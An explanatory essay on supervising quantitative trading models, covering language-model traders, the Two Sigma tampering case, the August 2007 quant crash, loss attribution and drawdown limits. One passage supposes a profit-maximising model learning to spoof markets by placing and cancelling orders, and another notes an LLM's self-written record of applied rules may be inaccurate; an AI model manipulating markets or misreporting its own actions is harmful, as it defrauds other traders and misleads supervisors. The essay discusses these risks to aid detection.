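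Language models also create a new way for a backtest to use information from the future. If a model's training data include news from the test period, it may already have learned which shares did well. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues chose older models whose training ended before the test began. They also note that a delayed response from the model's provider can leave the portfolio without a signal when the market opens.

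Several firms may depend on the same outside model. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, argues that strategies adapted from one pretrained model share many of its signals and so share some of its risk. Their performance could fall together as the model ages or when a better one appears. A firm could therefore run three differently named strategies that all depend on one set of forecasts.

A language-model trader may follow instructions written in ordinary text, which people or other programs can rewrite. A small change in wording can alter the strategy even if the code stays the same. The supervisor therefore has to treat the instructions as part of the model and keep every version.

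### SHARP: trading rules that a person can read

SHARP replaces free-form instructions with a list of at most 18 if-then rules. One rule cuts all forecasts of rising prices by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the US stock market, is above 25. Another weakens the signal from news by 70% if the share has already moved more than 3% in the same direction over the past five days. Each day, the language model reads news about 16 shares, forecasts their returns and lists the rules it applied. Ordinary code then buys the five highest-ranked shares and bets against the five lowest.

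To improve the rules, the system simulates four months of trading and gives the 20 worst days to an AI agent, which looks for mistakes that occurred on at least three of them. Another agent proposes up to three changes to the rules. The system accepts the revised rules if their return in a separate month is no more than half a percentage point below the best return so far. After five rounds, it tests the best rules on the next two months without further changes.

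On 16 May 2025, for example, the language model predicted that Nvidia, which had already gained 16.1% in five days, would rise by 5%. In the simulation the share lost 2.8%. The agent found the same excess optimism on 17 of the 20 worst days and recommended giving such news less weight. A supervisor can read this reasoning and disagree with it.

The agent looks only at the worst days, so it can't tell whether the rule it links to those losses also produced the best days. Chen and colleagues also show a version for technology shares in which the same rule was reversed, so that a recent rise became a reason to buy. Both changes sound plausible, but a rule can be readable and still be wrong. With the reversed rule, the supervisor at least knows to expect losses when the rally in technology shares ends.

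The revised rules returned an average of 20.9% across three sectors with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.6% for the original rules. With GPT-4.1-mini, the return rose from −4.4% to 13.4%. FinCon, an existing system, averaged 15.9% and outperformed SHARP in biotechnology.

The most useful result for a supervisor is that a version free to rewrite its instructions lost 12.1% on technology shares with GPT-4o-mini. Starting from the same rules, SHARP made 33.2%, and the unedited rules made 7.3%. In one example, free rewriting let the 30% cut for a high VIX drift to about 40%, with no record of which trading days had prompted the change.

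The evidence is thin, though. The test covered 122 trading days in three periods, and Chen and colleagues don't claim statistical proof of long-term profits. SHARP's highest Sharpe ratio was 2.45, for technology shares. Ignoring costs, a worthless strategy would do at least that well over 122 days about 4% of the time. The main results cover six combinations of language model and sector, and the best of six independent worthless strategies would reach 2.45 about a quarter of the time. The simulation also assumes that the system can always trade at the opening price and that its orders don't move prices.

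Even the record of which rules the system applied may be wrong, because the language model writes that record and no separate program enforces the rules. Chen and colleagues see it as an advantage that a person can override one rule without rerunning the whole process. This is convenient, but the firm then trades with a version of the system that nobody has tested.

### The altered models at Two Sigma

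Written rules and approved settings don't help much if someone can change them unnoticed. According to an SEC order, employees at Two Sigma, a large American quantitative investment firm, had recognised vulnerabilities in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm didn't address them until August 2023. In the meantime, an employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts, then agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties to settle the SEC's charges.

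The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that between November 2021 and August 2023, a developer secretly altered at least 14 models he or she had created or helped create. Each model was supposed to make its own forecasts, but the changes allegedly made them largely copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. According to the SEC, the firm therefore traded in amounts and concentrations it hadn't intended, while the developer collected millions of dollars in performance-related pay. Prosecutors have brought a parallel criminal case. The law firm Foley reports that the indictment also accuses the developer of changing more parameters to hide the earlier tampering after the firm had discovered it.

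This was a malfunction, but a supervisor might not have noticed it from profit alone, because the copied forecasts came from models the firm already used. The harm was the loss of diversification. Two unrelated models with equal volatility and a Sharpe ratio of 1 each have a combined ratio of about 1.4, while a model and its copy still have a ratio of 1. A supervisor could check whether the forecasts of supposedly different models have become more alike, and compare the live settings with the approved ones.

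The weakness persisted even though staff had discovered it more than two and a half years before the first alleged change. That was ample time to require a second person's approval for new settings. The SEC found that the firm had no written policies to deal with the vulnerabilities and had failed to supervise the employee.

### Does the supervisor have to be able to build the model?

There is a good argument that supervisors need to be able to read code. A supervisor who can't may have to accept whatever the programmer says, as one compliance officer complained in the 2021 interviews. They may also miss an error in the backtest that an experienced developer would spot quickly.

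But if the SEC's account of Two Sigma is right, the person who altered the models was able to build them, and the firm lacked an independent check. Requiring the supervisor to be able to build a whole model would also rule out many people who build models for a living. López de Prado writes that every successful quantitative firm he knows divides the work among specialists and checks the quality of each stage independently. He compares a researcher who has to develop a strategy alone to a car worker who has to build the whole car. This is one practitioner's experience, and he is writing about research teams rather than supervisors, but it suggests that few people could build a large firm's model from start to finish.

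Challenging a model takes different knowledge from writing one:

| To challenge the model | To write the model |
|---|---|
| Ask how many versions the researchers tried, and correct the Sharpe ratio | Design the search and program the backtest |
| Check that every item of data was available at the time of the trade | Build the system that collects and cleans the data |
| Ask which inputs matter most and whether they fit the stated reason for profit | Choose the learning method and train the model |
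| Ask for results without the best observations or with higher trading costs | Write the code that runs these tests |
| Compare the live version and settings with the approved ones | Release new versions |

The left-hand column is still demanding. The supervisor needs enough statistics to notice when an answer makes no sense, and enough authority to delay a launch until they get a better one. They also need access to someone who can rerun the tests and whose pay doesn't depend on the model. Nobody seems to have compared supervisors who can write models with supervisors who can't, so this division is a judgement rather than a research finding. It probably suits a systematic fund better than a high-frequency desk, where the supervisor may have only seconds to understand an error message.

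## What must the supervisor know about markets?

A supervisor can know a model thoroughly and still misread its losses, because other firms' trades cause some of them. When a fund with similar holdings has to sell quickly, prices move against the model even though the model hasn't changed. A supervisor who sells then pushes prices down further and may lock in a loss that would have reversed.

Knowledge of markets is useful here only if it changes what the supervisor does. The main questions, and the data that help to answer them, are:

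| Subject | Question | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity and price impact | How far would prices move if the firm sold the model's positions today? | Trading volume, the gap between buying and selling prices, the firm's recent trading costs |
| Crowding | Who else holds these positions, and might they have to sell? | Brokers' reports on hedge funds, the number of shares investors have bet against, unusual volume |
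| Shared risk factors | Did other shares with the same traits move the same way? | Daily returns of standard factor portfolios |
| Market conditions | Has the model traded through anything like this before? | Current volatility and correlations, compared with the backtest period |
| Scheduled events | Does something on the calendar explain today's prices or volume? | Dates of company results, central bank decisions and index changes |
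| Halts and exchange rules | Can the firm trade this share, and on what terms? | Exchange notices and status messages |
| Manipulation | Would these orders make sense to someone who wanted them to trade? | The full order record, including cancelled orders |

### Liquidity and price impact

A share is liquid if investors can trade a lot of it without moving its price much. The movement that an order causes is its price impact, which a common rule of thumb puts at roughly

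daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose the $100 million model holds 50 positions of $2 million, each in a share that trades $20 million a day and typically moves 2% a day. Selling everything in one day would cost about 2% × √0.1, or 0.63% of the portfolio, which is $630,000. If daily moves double to 4% and trading volume halves, the same sale would cost about $1.8 million. The rule describes ordinary trading, so the real cost could be higher if other firms are selling the same shares.

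Knowledge of markets matters when the supervisor is choosing between pausing the model and selling its positions. Pausing doesn't move prices, but the firm keeps its positions and their risk. Selling removes the risk, but the price is usually worst on the days when the supervisor most wants to sell.

### Crowding and shared risk factors

When firms crowd into the same positions, one firm's selling causes losses for the others. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, illustrate this with a deliberately pointless strategy. Suppose several large hedge funds buy US shares with odd identification numbers and short (bet against) those with even numbers. If one fund has to close its positions quickly, all the others lose money, whether or not the strategy made sense.

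Real funds resemble each other because they search the same historical data, find the same patterns and often use the same commercial risk software. As a result, they tend to be exposed to the same factors, traits that many shares have in common and that make their prices move together. Value shares, for example, are cheap compared with the company's assets or earnings, and momentum shares have been rising.

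A factor portfolio buys the shares with the most of a trait and shorts those with the least, so its daily return shows how the trait performed. The supervisor can't see other firms' holdings but can see these returns. If a standard momentum portfolio lost 4% last week, a loss in a momentum model needs much less explaining.

### August 2007, day by day

In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful quantitative hedge funds had record losses, while most other investors noticed little until Thursday. The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts the ones that did better. It profits when these price moves reverse and loses when they continue, as they do when somebody spends several days selling a large portfolio.

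The strategy's average return had fallen from 1.38% a day in 1995, ignoring costs, to 0.15% in 2006. Khandani and Lo argue that funds borrowed more to make up for this kind of decline. They calculate that by 2006 the strategy needed about $8 of positions, long and short together, for every dollar of capital to earn what it had earned in 1998. With that leverage, it would have performed as follows:

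- Tuesday 7 August: a loss of 4.64%, although the US stock market rose.
- Wednesday 8 August: a loss of 11.33%, and the market rose again.
- Thursday 9 August: a loss of 11.43%. This time the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell too, by 2.95%.
- Friday 10 August: a gain of 23.67%.

Even without the extra borrowing, the three-day loss was 6.85%, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the previous year's volatility. By the following week the press was reporting that some of the best-known funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Yet the leveraged strategy's daily returns from Monday to Friday add up to only −1.72% (about −5.5% if compounded), so someone who looked only at weekly figures might have missed most of the swings within the week.

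Khandani and Lo's explanation is forced selling. They think a large fund or bank trading desk, perhaps short of cash after losses on mortgage-related investments, sold a portfolio of shares very quickly. This caused losses for everyone with similar positions. On Wednesday and Thursday many of those firms cut their own positions, some by choice and others because their lenders insisted, and this pushed prices further. By Thursday's close the selling had ended or new buyers had noticed the bargains, and prices recovered sharply.

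The rebound is the best evidence for this account, because a permanent failure of the strategies would probably not have reversed in a day. Khandani and Lo also note that losses were worst in mid-sized companies, which they expect such funds to prefer. But they had no access to the firms' positions and describe their hypotheses as tentative.

A portfolio worth $100 million on Tuesday morning shows what cutting midway would have cost. The figures use the simulated returns, keep the leverage the same each day unless the supervisor intervenes, and ignore the cost of selling:

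| Decision | Value on Thursday evening | Value on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Keep trading | $74.9 million | $92.6 million |
| Halve positions on Wednesday evening | $79.7 million | $89.2 million |
| Sell everything on Wednesday evening | $84.6 million | $84.6 million |
| Sell everything on Thursday evening | $74.9 million | $74.9 million |

On Thursday evening, the supervisor who had sold on Wednesday looked wisest. By Friday evening, selling on Wednesday had cost $8 million and waiting until Thursday had cost nearly $18 million. Khandani and Lo call the risk cuts before Thursday's opening "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Another day of forced selling would have reversed the ranking. A firm whose lender withdrew credit couldn't have kept trading anyway.

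### What the supervisor could have known

Khandani and Lo (2008) studied the episode again using trade-by-trade data, in a second paper also titled *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They trace the selling to two bursts, one from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and another from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also suggest that some high-frequency firms, which normally help steady prices by buying what others are selling, withdrew starting on 8 August.

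There were signs before then. Value portfolios had drifted downwards since the start of July. Average daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange was 2.9 billion shares in the week of 23 July and 3.6 billion two weeks later, then fell back to a more normal 1.9 billion in the week of 20 August. By 26 July the estimated price impact of a trade was about 50% higher than on 2 July. Khandani and Lo calculate that a $5,000 trade now moved the price as much as a $353,000 trade had before, but that comparison depends on their logarithmic formula, and the 50% increase gives a better sense of the change.

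A well-equipped firm could have measured all of this at the time, but it couldn't have known who was selling or how much they had left to sell. Goldman Sachs's asset management arm, which ran one of the worst-hit funds, concluded that it wasn't clear there had been any obvious early warning signs, and Khandani and Lo found the signs they describe with hindsight.

The signs did justify some caution, I think it fair to infer, even though they didn't amount to a forecast.

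Running the $100 million model at half size for the last two weeks of July would have cost about $200,000 in expected profit, plus trading costs, which is small compared with the losses in the table. But signs like these also appear in months when no such losses follow, and the cost of repeated precautions adds up.

By Thursday 9 August, the day before the rebound, an investment bank had attributed the losses in a research note to funds selling to reduce their borrowing. A supervisor who read the note had the right explanation but still could not tell when the selling would stop.

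### Quantitative funds in 2025 and 2026

The losses of summer 2025 came much more slowly. *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), by MSCI, a company that sells indexes and risk models, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quantitative equity managers lost 4.2% between June and late July. US shares rose by about 8% over the same period. Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025) reported Goldman's view that the funds lost money as they tried to leave crowded trades, especially bets against shares that then rose.

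The recovery was only partial. According to Reuters' *How hedge funds performed in turbulent July* (2025), Goldman calculated that systematic equity funds won back half of their July losses after the 25th and ended the month down 2%. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reported that Morgan Stanley put the recovery at about 30%. The banks see different clients, so neither figure covers the whole industry.

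A slow loss like this is easier to mistake for degradation than a sudden one like the crash of 2007. For the $100 million model, losing 4.2% or more over those 38 trading days would happen by chance about 7% of the time. An average across many funds should fluctuate less than a single model, so the same loss was more unusual for the group. A supervisor who compared the model only with its own history would have seen an unlucky summer. Checking heavily shorted shares as well would have shown that other firms had the same problem.

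Later episodes also involved crowded trades. Mackenzie (2025) reported in *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* that systematic funds lost money every day at the start of October 2025 but were still up 11.3% for the year. In the summer of 2026, their gain for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8% in just over two weeks, according to CNA's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* (2026).

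In October 2026, investors sold shares connected with artificial intelligence, and the losses spread across different types of fund. The Business Times' *Global hedge funds hammered by AI sell-off this week* cites Goldman's finding that stock-pickers, systematic funds and multi-strategy funds had all fallen by more than 0.8% on the same day three times that year. This hadn't happened between the Covid-19 pandemic and the end of 2025. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that an index of equity market-neutral funds, which try to avoid depending on the overall market, lost 2.48% that month, its worst October on record.

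Loss limits can turn a fall in prices into forced selling. Multi-strategy funds divide their money among separate teams, and many make a team start selling once it has lost 5% and may close it after 7.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Lessons from a miserable month for hedge funds*. Reuters' *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026) reports that the research firm PivotalPath saw growing overlap among the ten largest of these funds. With such overlap, one team's forced selling could cause losses for another. A supervisor therefore needs to know their own firm's loss limits and roughly what limits are common elsewhere.

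### How to split a loss into its causes

Suppose the $100 million model loses $3 million in a week when the market falls by 2%. The supervisor multiplies each of the model's exposures by what happened to it, subtracts trading costs and attributes the remainder to the model's own forecasts:

| Part | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market exposure | $20 million × −2% | −$0.40 million |
| Momentum factor | $40 million × −4% | −$1.60 million |
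| Bets against heavily shorted shares | −$15 million × 3% | −$0.45 million |
| Trading costs | $100 million traded × 0.15% | −$0.15 million |
| Model's own forecasts | What remains | −$0.40 million |
| Total | | −$3.00 million |

The $40 million exposure means that the model behaves as if it had that amount in a standard momentum portfolio. The supervisor can estimate this from the shares the model holds or from how its past returns moved with the factor. The supervisor should use the exposure from before the loss, because the model may have changed its positions during the week.

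Here more than half of the loss came from momentum, so the next step is to look for crowding and check that the firm can survive a further fall. Trading costs were three times the usual 0.05%, which suggests that liquidity was poor and is a reason to trade more slowly. Only the remaining $400,000 is direct evidence against the model's forecasts, and a loss of that size in a single week is weak evidence.

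A supervisor can use this method to excuse a failing model, though. If momentum is the model's stated source of profit, the $1.6 million is a loss on the bet that investors are paying for. The loss may not come from a fault in the program, but the supervisor should still count it when judging whether the strategy works.

The remainder can also be misleading. MSCI found that in 2025, heavily shorted shares with certain other traits, such as high volatility, rose more than the sum of the separate factors predicted. For a model that had shorted these shares, a simple split of the loss would have attributed the extra loss to the model's own forecasts. MSCI had no access to the funds' holdings and sells the crowding measures it recommends, but its warning about adding up separate factors applies whichever software a firm uses.

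### Market conditions, scheduled events and trading halts

It is easy to blame a bad month on a change in the market, so the supervisor should say which measurement has changed. If share prices are twice as volatile as at any time in the backtest, the backtest is a poor guide to how the model will behave, and smaller positions are reasonable until there is more evidence. If volatility and correlations are within their usual range, the supervisor needs another explanation.

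Scheduled events can produce strange data even when nothing is broken. On 22 June 2007, trading volume jumped because funds that follow the Russell share indexes had to adjust their holdings, as everybody expected. A model that treats high volume as a sign of news could misread such a day. On 18 September, when the US central bank cut interest rates by half a percentage point, Khandani and Lo's factor portfolios dropped and then recovered over the next two days. If the backtest includes dozens of similar days, the model's expected return already takes them into account, so a scheduled event isn't a reason to switch the model off.

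The supervisor must know when trading can halt, because a halt limits what the supervisor can do. In the United States, share trading normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again when the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Exchanges can also halt a single share. The supervisor then can't sell it, and its last price may be badly out of date. If the model keeps trading the shares meant to balance that position, the firm can end up with a one-sided bet, so the supervisor may need to pause those trades.

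### Orders that may count as manipulation

US futures law bans spoofing, which is placing an order intending to cancel it before it trades. A spoofer might place large buy orders to make demand look strong, sell a small amount at the higher price and then cancel the buy orders. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. In a wash trade, the same owner is on both sides, which creates a false appearance of market activity.

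A model can produce these patterns without anyone at the firm planning it. One trained only to maximise profit might learn to place and cancel orders because doing so moves the price in its favour, and two of the firm's models might trade with each other by accident. European law also covers orders that are likely to give a misleading signal, so good intentions may not be a sufficient defence.

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. Profit figures won't reveal it, so the supervisor has to look at the orders themselves, especially large ones that the model repeatedly cancels just after a small trade on the other side. Cancelling many orders isn't suspicious in itself, since firms that quote prices all day do it constantly.

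### The broken-leg case

The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The equivalent in trading is a decisive fact missing from the model's data.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $40 when a buyer offers $55 a share in cash. The price jumps to $54, and the momentum model, which uses only price data, buys 1,850 shares because the price has risen. If the deal goes through, the trading firm makes $1,850. If it collapses and the price returns to $40, the firm loses $25,900. A rival bidder could offer more, but the usual reason for buying a rising share no longer applies. The supervisor has good reason to exclude that share until the deal closes or fails.

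If a share is suspended and the data feed keeps repeating its last price, the model may treat the share as unusually safe even though nobody can trade it.

In both cases, the supervisor can point to an announcement that anyone can check, and the fact affects one position for a limited time. They should also confirm that the model lacks the information. A model that uses news data may already have accounted for the takeover, in which case an override would count it twice.

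A belief that "technology shares have further to fall" is a weaker reason to override the model, even if the person who holds it is well informed. Other investors have probably heard the same arguments, so prices may already reflect them, and no event will show the supervisor when to end the override. A Goldman executive quoted by Reuters said that many hedge funds cut their risk before the American midterm elections in November 2026, chased the rally the day after and were caught out when shares fell on the Thursday. These funds weren't overruling trading models, but their example shows how quickly a reasonable opinion about the market can prove wrong.

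During the forced selling of August 2007, a supervisor could have known by Thursday why the model was losing money, but not the decisive fact, which was how much the other funds still had to sell. However, a supervisor whose lender had just called to withdraw the firm's credit knew something that was not in any price history, and had to cut the positions that day.

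## How large a loss is consistent with a healthy model?

A model with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 and a volatility of 10% can fall 15% below its peak, or stay below it for two years, through bad luck alone. For the $100 million model, a 15% drawdown is $15 million, one and a half times its average yearly profit. These figures depend on the assumed Sharpe ratio, which is hard to measure.

### How precisely can anyone measure a Sharpe ratio?

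A measured Sharpe ratio comes from a limited number of returns, so another stretch of history would give a different figure. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how much it varies. If returns are independent and normally distributed, its standard error (the typical distance between the measured and the true ratio) is roughly

√((1 + SR²/2) ÷ n)

where SR is the ratio per period and n is the number of periods. With daily returns over T years, n is 252T. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1 is only 0.063 per day, so SR²/2 is about 0.002 and hardly matters. Multiplying by √252 turns the daily error into a yearly one:

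√252 × √(1 ÷ 252T) = 1/√T

The error is 1 after one year and 0.5 after four. In its first year, the $100 million model could easily show a ratio anywhere between −1 and 3. Hourly data wouldn't help much, because the error depends on the number of years covered, not on how often the data is sampled.

Suppose the firm wants a test that a worthless model passes only 5% of the time and a good one passes 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. The time it needs follows in three steps:

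1. A worthless model scores above 1.645/√T only 5% of the time, so that is the pass mark.
2. A model with a true Sharpe ratio of S scores above S − 0.842/√T in 80% of cases.
3. Setting the two equal gives T = (2.487/S)², or about 6.2/S² years.

It therefore takes about six years to tell a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0, with a measured ratio of 0.66 as the pass mark. For a ratio of 3 it takes about eight months, and for 0.5 about 25 years.

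*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists ignoring statistical power as a common mistake in using the ratio, and it is an easy one to make with a new model. After one year, a model with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 passes the 5% test only about 26% of the time, so a good model will usually fail it.

The error is larger when returns are skewed towards large losses. Slides from QWAFAFEW (2017), a group for quantitative investors, give a formula by Mertens that adds skewness and kurtosis to Lo's. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10 in daily returns, the error grows by about 9% for a Sharpe ratio of 1 and 24% for a ratio of 2.5. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for returns whose volatility comes in bursts.

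Machine-learning models have a further problem because their trading signals are themselves estimates. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (2026) corrects for this and finds that the measured ratios barely change, but their standard errors can change substantially. The six-year figure assumes well-behaved returns and a fixed trading rule.

### The drawdown on a given day

Few firms will wait six years before questioning a model. Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, propose a test based on the current drawdown instead. All three worked at Capital Fund Management, a Paris firm that runs strategies of this kind.

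They treat cumulative profit as a Brownian motion with drift, so it rises at a steady average rate while independent, normally distributed shocks push it up and down. If profit is measured in units of annual volatility, the drift equals the Sharpe ratio, which alone determines how often drawdowns of any given size occur. They then ask how far a model's profit is below its peak after ten years (the depth) and how long ago that peak was (the length).

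A healthy model exceeds each of these limits with a probability of 5%:

- Depth: about 1.5/S annual volatilities.
- Length: about 2.14/S² years.

The first limit is simple to derive. Once a model has run for long enough, the chance that it is more than *d* annual volatilities below its peak is e^(−2Sd). Setting this to 0.05 gives d = ln(20)/2S, or 1.498/S. For models with a volatility of $10 million a year, the limits are:

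| Sharpe ratio | 5% depth | 5% length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $30 million | about 7 years |
| 1 | $15 million | 2.1 years |
| 2 | $7.5 million | 6 months |
| 3 | $5 million | 3 months |

(At a ratio of 0.5 the formula for length gives 8.6 years, but a ten-year history leaves less room for such long drawdowns.)

On the same assumptions, the $100 million model is at least $3.5 million below its peak half the time. The $5 million drawdown between June and August in the earlier example is unremarkable, because a healthy model that has run for years is at least that far down about 37% of the time. A newer model has had less time to fall. After one year, it has a 5% chance of being at least roughly $12 million below its peak.

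Using an uncorrected backtest Sharpe ratio makes the limits much too tight. In the earlier example, the uncorrected ratio of 1.5 gives limits of $10 million in depth and just under a year in duration, while the corrected ratio of 0.94 gives about $16 million and 2.4 years. A supervisor who used the tighter limits would find a healthy model beyond its depth limit about 15% of the time instead of 5%.

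### Three explanations for a breach

If the drawdown reaches $20 million, there are three possible explanations, according to Rej and colleagues. The trading model may be healthy but unlucky, the assumed Sharpe ratio may be too high, or the Brownian model may understate how often deep drawdowns happen. The Brownian model can understate this because real returns have more extreme days than it assumes, changing volatility or a tendency for losses to follow losses. Rej and colleagues still recommend the Brownian limits as a benchmark because they prefer to err on the side of caution.

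The test can't show whether a loss comes from bad luck or from a Sharpe ratio that was overestimated from the start. It also assumes that the ratio stays constant, so it can't show whether a poor model has degraded or never worked as well as the backtest suggested. To find out, the supervisor needs other evidence, starting with how the researchers chose the model.

How much a large loss should lower the supervisor's confidence in a model depends on the earlier evidence for it. Suppose the true Sharpe ratio is either 1 or 0.5. After ten years, the better model is more than $15 million below its peak about 5% of the time, and the weaker one about 21% of the time. If the supervisor had thought the two equally likely, a loss that large raises the probability of the weaker model to 81%. But if careful testing had made the supervisor 90% sure of the better model, the same loss lowers that probability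 only to 68%.

Rej and colleagues also suggest lowering the assumed ratio until the observed drawdown just fits within the 5% limit. For a drawdown of $20 million, that ratio is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. This is useful, but it is the highest ratio that passes the test, not the best estimate, so a supervisor who adopts it as the new forecast will probably still be too optimistic.

A drawdown's depth and length are more informative together than either is alone, because a deep drawdown normally takes time to build up. For a model with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, the 5% depth is about 0.95 times annual volatility, and only one in 20 drawdowns of that depth is less than about two months old. If the model loses that much in a week, the supervisor should check its orders, its data and whether other funds are selling before recalculating the Sharpe ratio.

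### The largest drawdown since launch

The 5% depth applies to the drawdown in progress on one date. Supervisors often think instead of the worst drawdown since the model went live, which may have ended long ago. That figure can grow over time but never shrink, so it needs a wider limit.

In *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, Landolfi (2026) calculates such limits by simulation. He generates 20,000 possible histories for each Sharpe ratio. For each one, he records the largest drawdown, the deepest loss below the starting point, the last date on which total profit was negative, and the longest gap between one peak and the next.

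The results below apply his table to the $100 million model with its Sharpe ratio of 1. The first figure in each cell is the median, and one healthy model in ten exceeds the second.

| Time since launch | Largest drawdown | Deepest loss below start | Last time below zero | Longest gap between peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $7.7m / $13.2m | $2.7m / $9.3m | 0.34 / 1.00 years | 0.39 / 0.82 years |
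| 2 years | $10.1m / $16.8m | $2.9m / $10.5m | 0.39 / 1.92 years | 0.65 / 1.37 years |
| 3 years | $11.6m / $18.9m | $3.1m / $11.0m | 0.42 / 2.37 years | 0.85 / 1.80 years |
| 5 years | $13.7m / $21.6m | $3.1m / $11.2m | 0.43 / 2.64 years | 1.17 / 2.43 years |

Within five years, the typical healthy model falls $13.7 million below its peak, and a large minority fall more than $15 million below. A supervisor who compares the drawdown with the $15 million limit every day therefore has far more than a 5% chance of raising a false alarm over the model's life.

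Landolfi calls the second figure the "worry line" and treats a breach as a reason to lower the assumed ratio or cut the strategy. A one-in-ten chance of a breach is a loose standard for either step, because a firm with 20 independent, healthy models should expect two of them to cross the line for largest drawdown.

For a model with a ratio of 2 after two years, the table gives a median of $7.5 million and a limit of $11.5 million. Landolfi's worked example gives a limit of 1.05 annual volatilities, or $10.5 million, which doesn't match the table.

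Landolfi checks his simulation against limits calculated from the exact 2017 formulas, which give 1.498 for depth and 2.144 for length at a ratio of 1. His simulated histories closely follow these limits, except at very low ratios. An earlier version was less accurate because it adjusted every history to have exactly the assumed average return. Each history then ended at the same profit, which removed many of the worst drawdowns. Readers spotted the mistake, but anyone building a similar simulation could easily repeat it.

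### Skewed returns, fat tails and bursts of volatility

Landolfi next keeps the Sharpe ratio at 1 and the volatility at $10 million, but changes the pattern of returns. His trend-following strategy has many small losses and a few large gains. His short-volatility strategy resembles selling insurance, with frequent small gains and an occasional huge loss. The market-neutral one has symmetrical returns with moderately fat tails (more extreme days than a normal distribution). In all three, volatile days cluster together. After three years, again with the median first and the one-in-ten limit second, he finds:

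| Strategy | Largest drawdown | Longest gap between peaks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent returns | $11.6m / $18.8m | 0.86 / 1.82 years |
| Trend-following | $12.4m / $19.7m | 0.98 / 1.96 years |
| Short-volatility | $10.5m / $24.8m | 0.62 / 1.56 years |
| Market-neutral | $12.1m / $20.0m | 0.87 / 1.85 years |
| Normal returns, uncertain Sharpe ratio | $11.8m / $23.2m | 0.87 / 2.36 years |

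The short-volatility strategy usually looks better than the benchmark, with a smaller median drawdown and a faster recovery, but its one-in-ten drawdown is about a third deeper. A supervisor who had watched it for three quiet years might set the limit far too tight.

A high Sharpe ratio reduces drawdowns less for the short-volatility strategy than for one with normal returns. When the ratio rises from 0.5 to 2, the one-in-ten drawdown falls from $24.5 million to $12.8 million with normal returns, but only from $28.8 million to $22.1 million for the short-volatility strategy. Landolfi writes that the differences between strategies are widest at low Sharpe ratios, but the gap between these drawdowns is wider at the higher ratio.

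In the last row of the table, each simulated model has its own true ratio, scattered around 1 with a standard error of 0.71. This raises the one-in-ten drawdown by 23% and the deepest loss below the start by 48%. Landolfi chose a cautious formula for the error. The daily formula gives 0.58 after three years, so the effect should be somewhat smaller, but still large enough to matter for any model with a short history.

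These strategies are invented, with plausible settings, and each differs from the benchmark in several ways at once, so they don't show the effect of skewness alone. The assumption that trend-following returns tend to continue from one day to the next is also questionable. *It's the autocorrelation, stupid*, a research note from the broker Newedge, found that the returns of managed futures funds, many of which follow trends, tended to reverse instead.

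Landolfi recommends that firms also calculate limits from the model's own returns. A program cuts the daily history into blocks, draws blocks at random to build thousands of new histories, and measures the drawdowns in each. Keeping whole blocks preserves bursts of volatility and runs of losses. If the returns come from a backtest, the firm should first reduce the average return to match the corrected Sharpe ratio, or the simulated models will recover too quickly. The method also can't produce a worse day than any in the data, which is a serious weakness for a strategy whose large losses are rare.

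### When losses tend to follow losses

Persistence, or positive serial correlation, means that good periods tend to be followed by good ones and bad periods by bad ones. It can arise because a model holds positions for weeks, or because other funds take weeks to sell similar positions.

Slight, short-lived persistence in returns has a modest effect on drawdowns. CXO Advisory, summarising a simulation study, reports that raising the correlation between successive returns from zero to 0.10 changes drawdown risk about as much as cutting the Sharpe ratio from 0.5 to 0.4. Under the 2017 formula, that cut in the Sharpe ratio would increase the 5% depth by a quarter.

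Persistence that fades slowly can increase drawdowns far more. Landolfi represents it with the Hurst exponent, H, which is 0.5 when returns are independent and higher when they persist. With daily volatility held constant, the one-in-ten drawdown over three years is twice as large at an H of 0.6 as at 0.5, and eight times as large at 0.8. For the $100 million model, an H of 0.6 would raise the limit from about $19 million to about $38 million.

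Nearly all of this increase comes from converting daily volatility into yearly volatility. Multiplying a daily figure by √252 assumes that gains and losses partly cancel out over time, but persistent ones cancel less. When Landolfi holds three-year volatility constant instead, persistence makes drawdowns shallower, by 28% at an H of 0.6. Lo makes the related point that multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 does not generally give the yearly ratio.

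A sensible check is to calculate yearly volatility separately from daily, weekly and monthly returns. If monthly returns imply 14% a year and daily returns imply 10%, limits based on 10% are too tight. The firm should also ask whether the model's returns justify its capital, because an extra $4 million of yearly risk has brought no extra profit. In Landolfi's simulations, 4% of models with independent returns are still at a loss after three years, compared with 33% of models with an H of 0.7.

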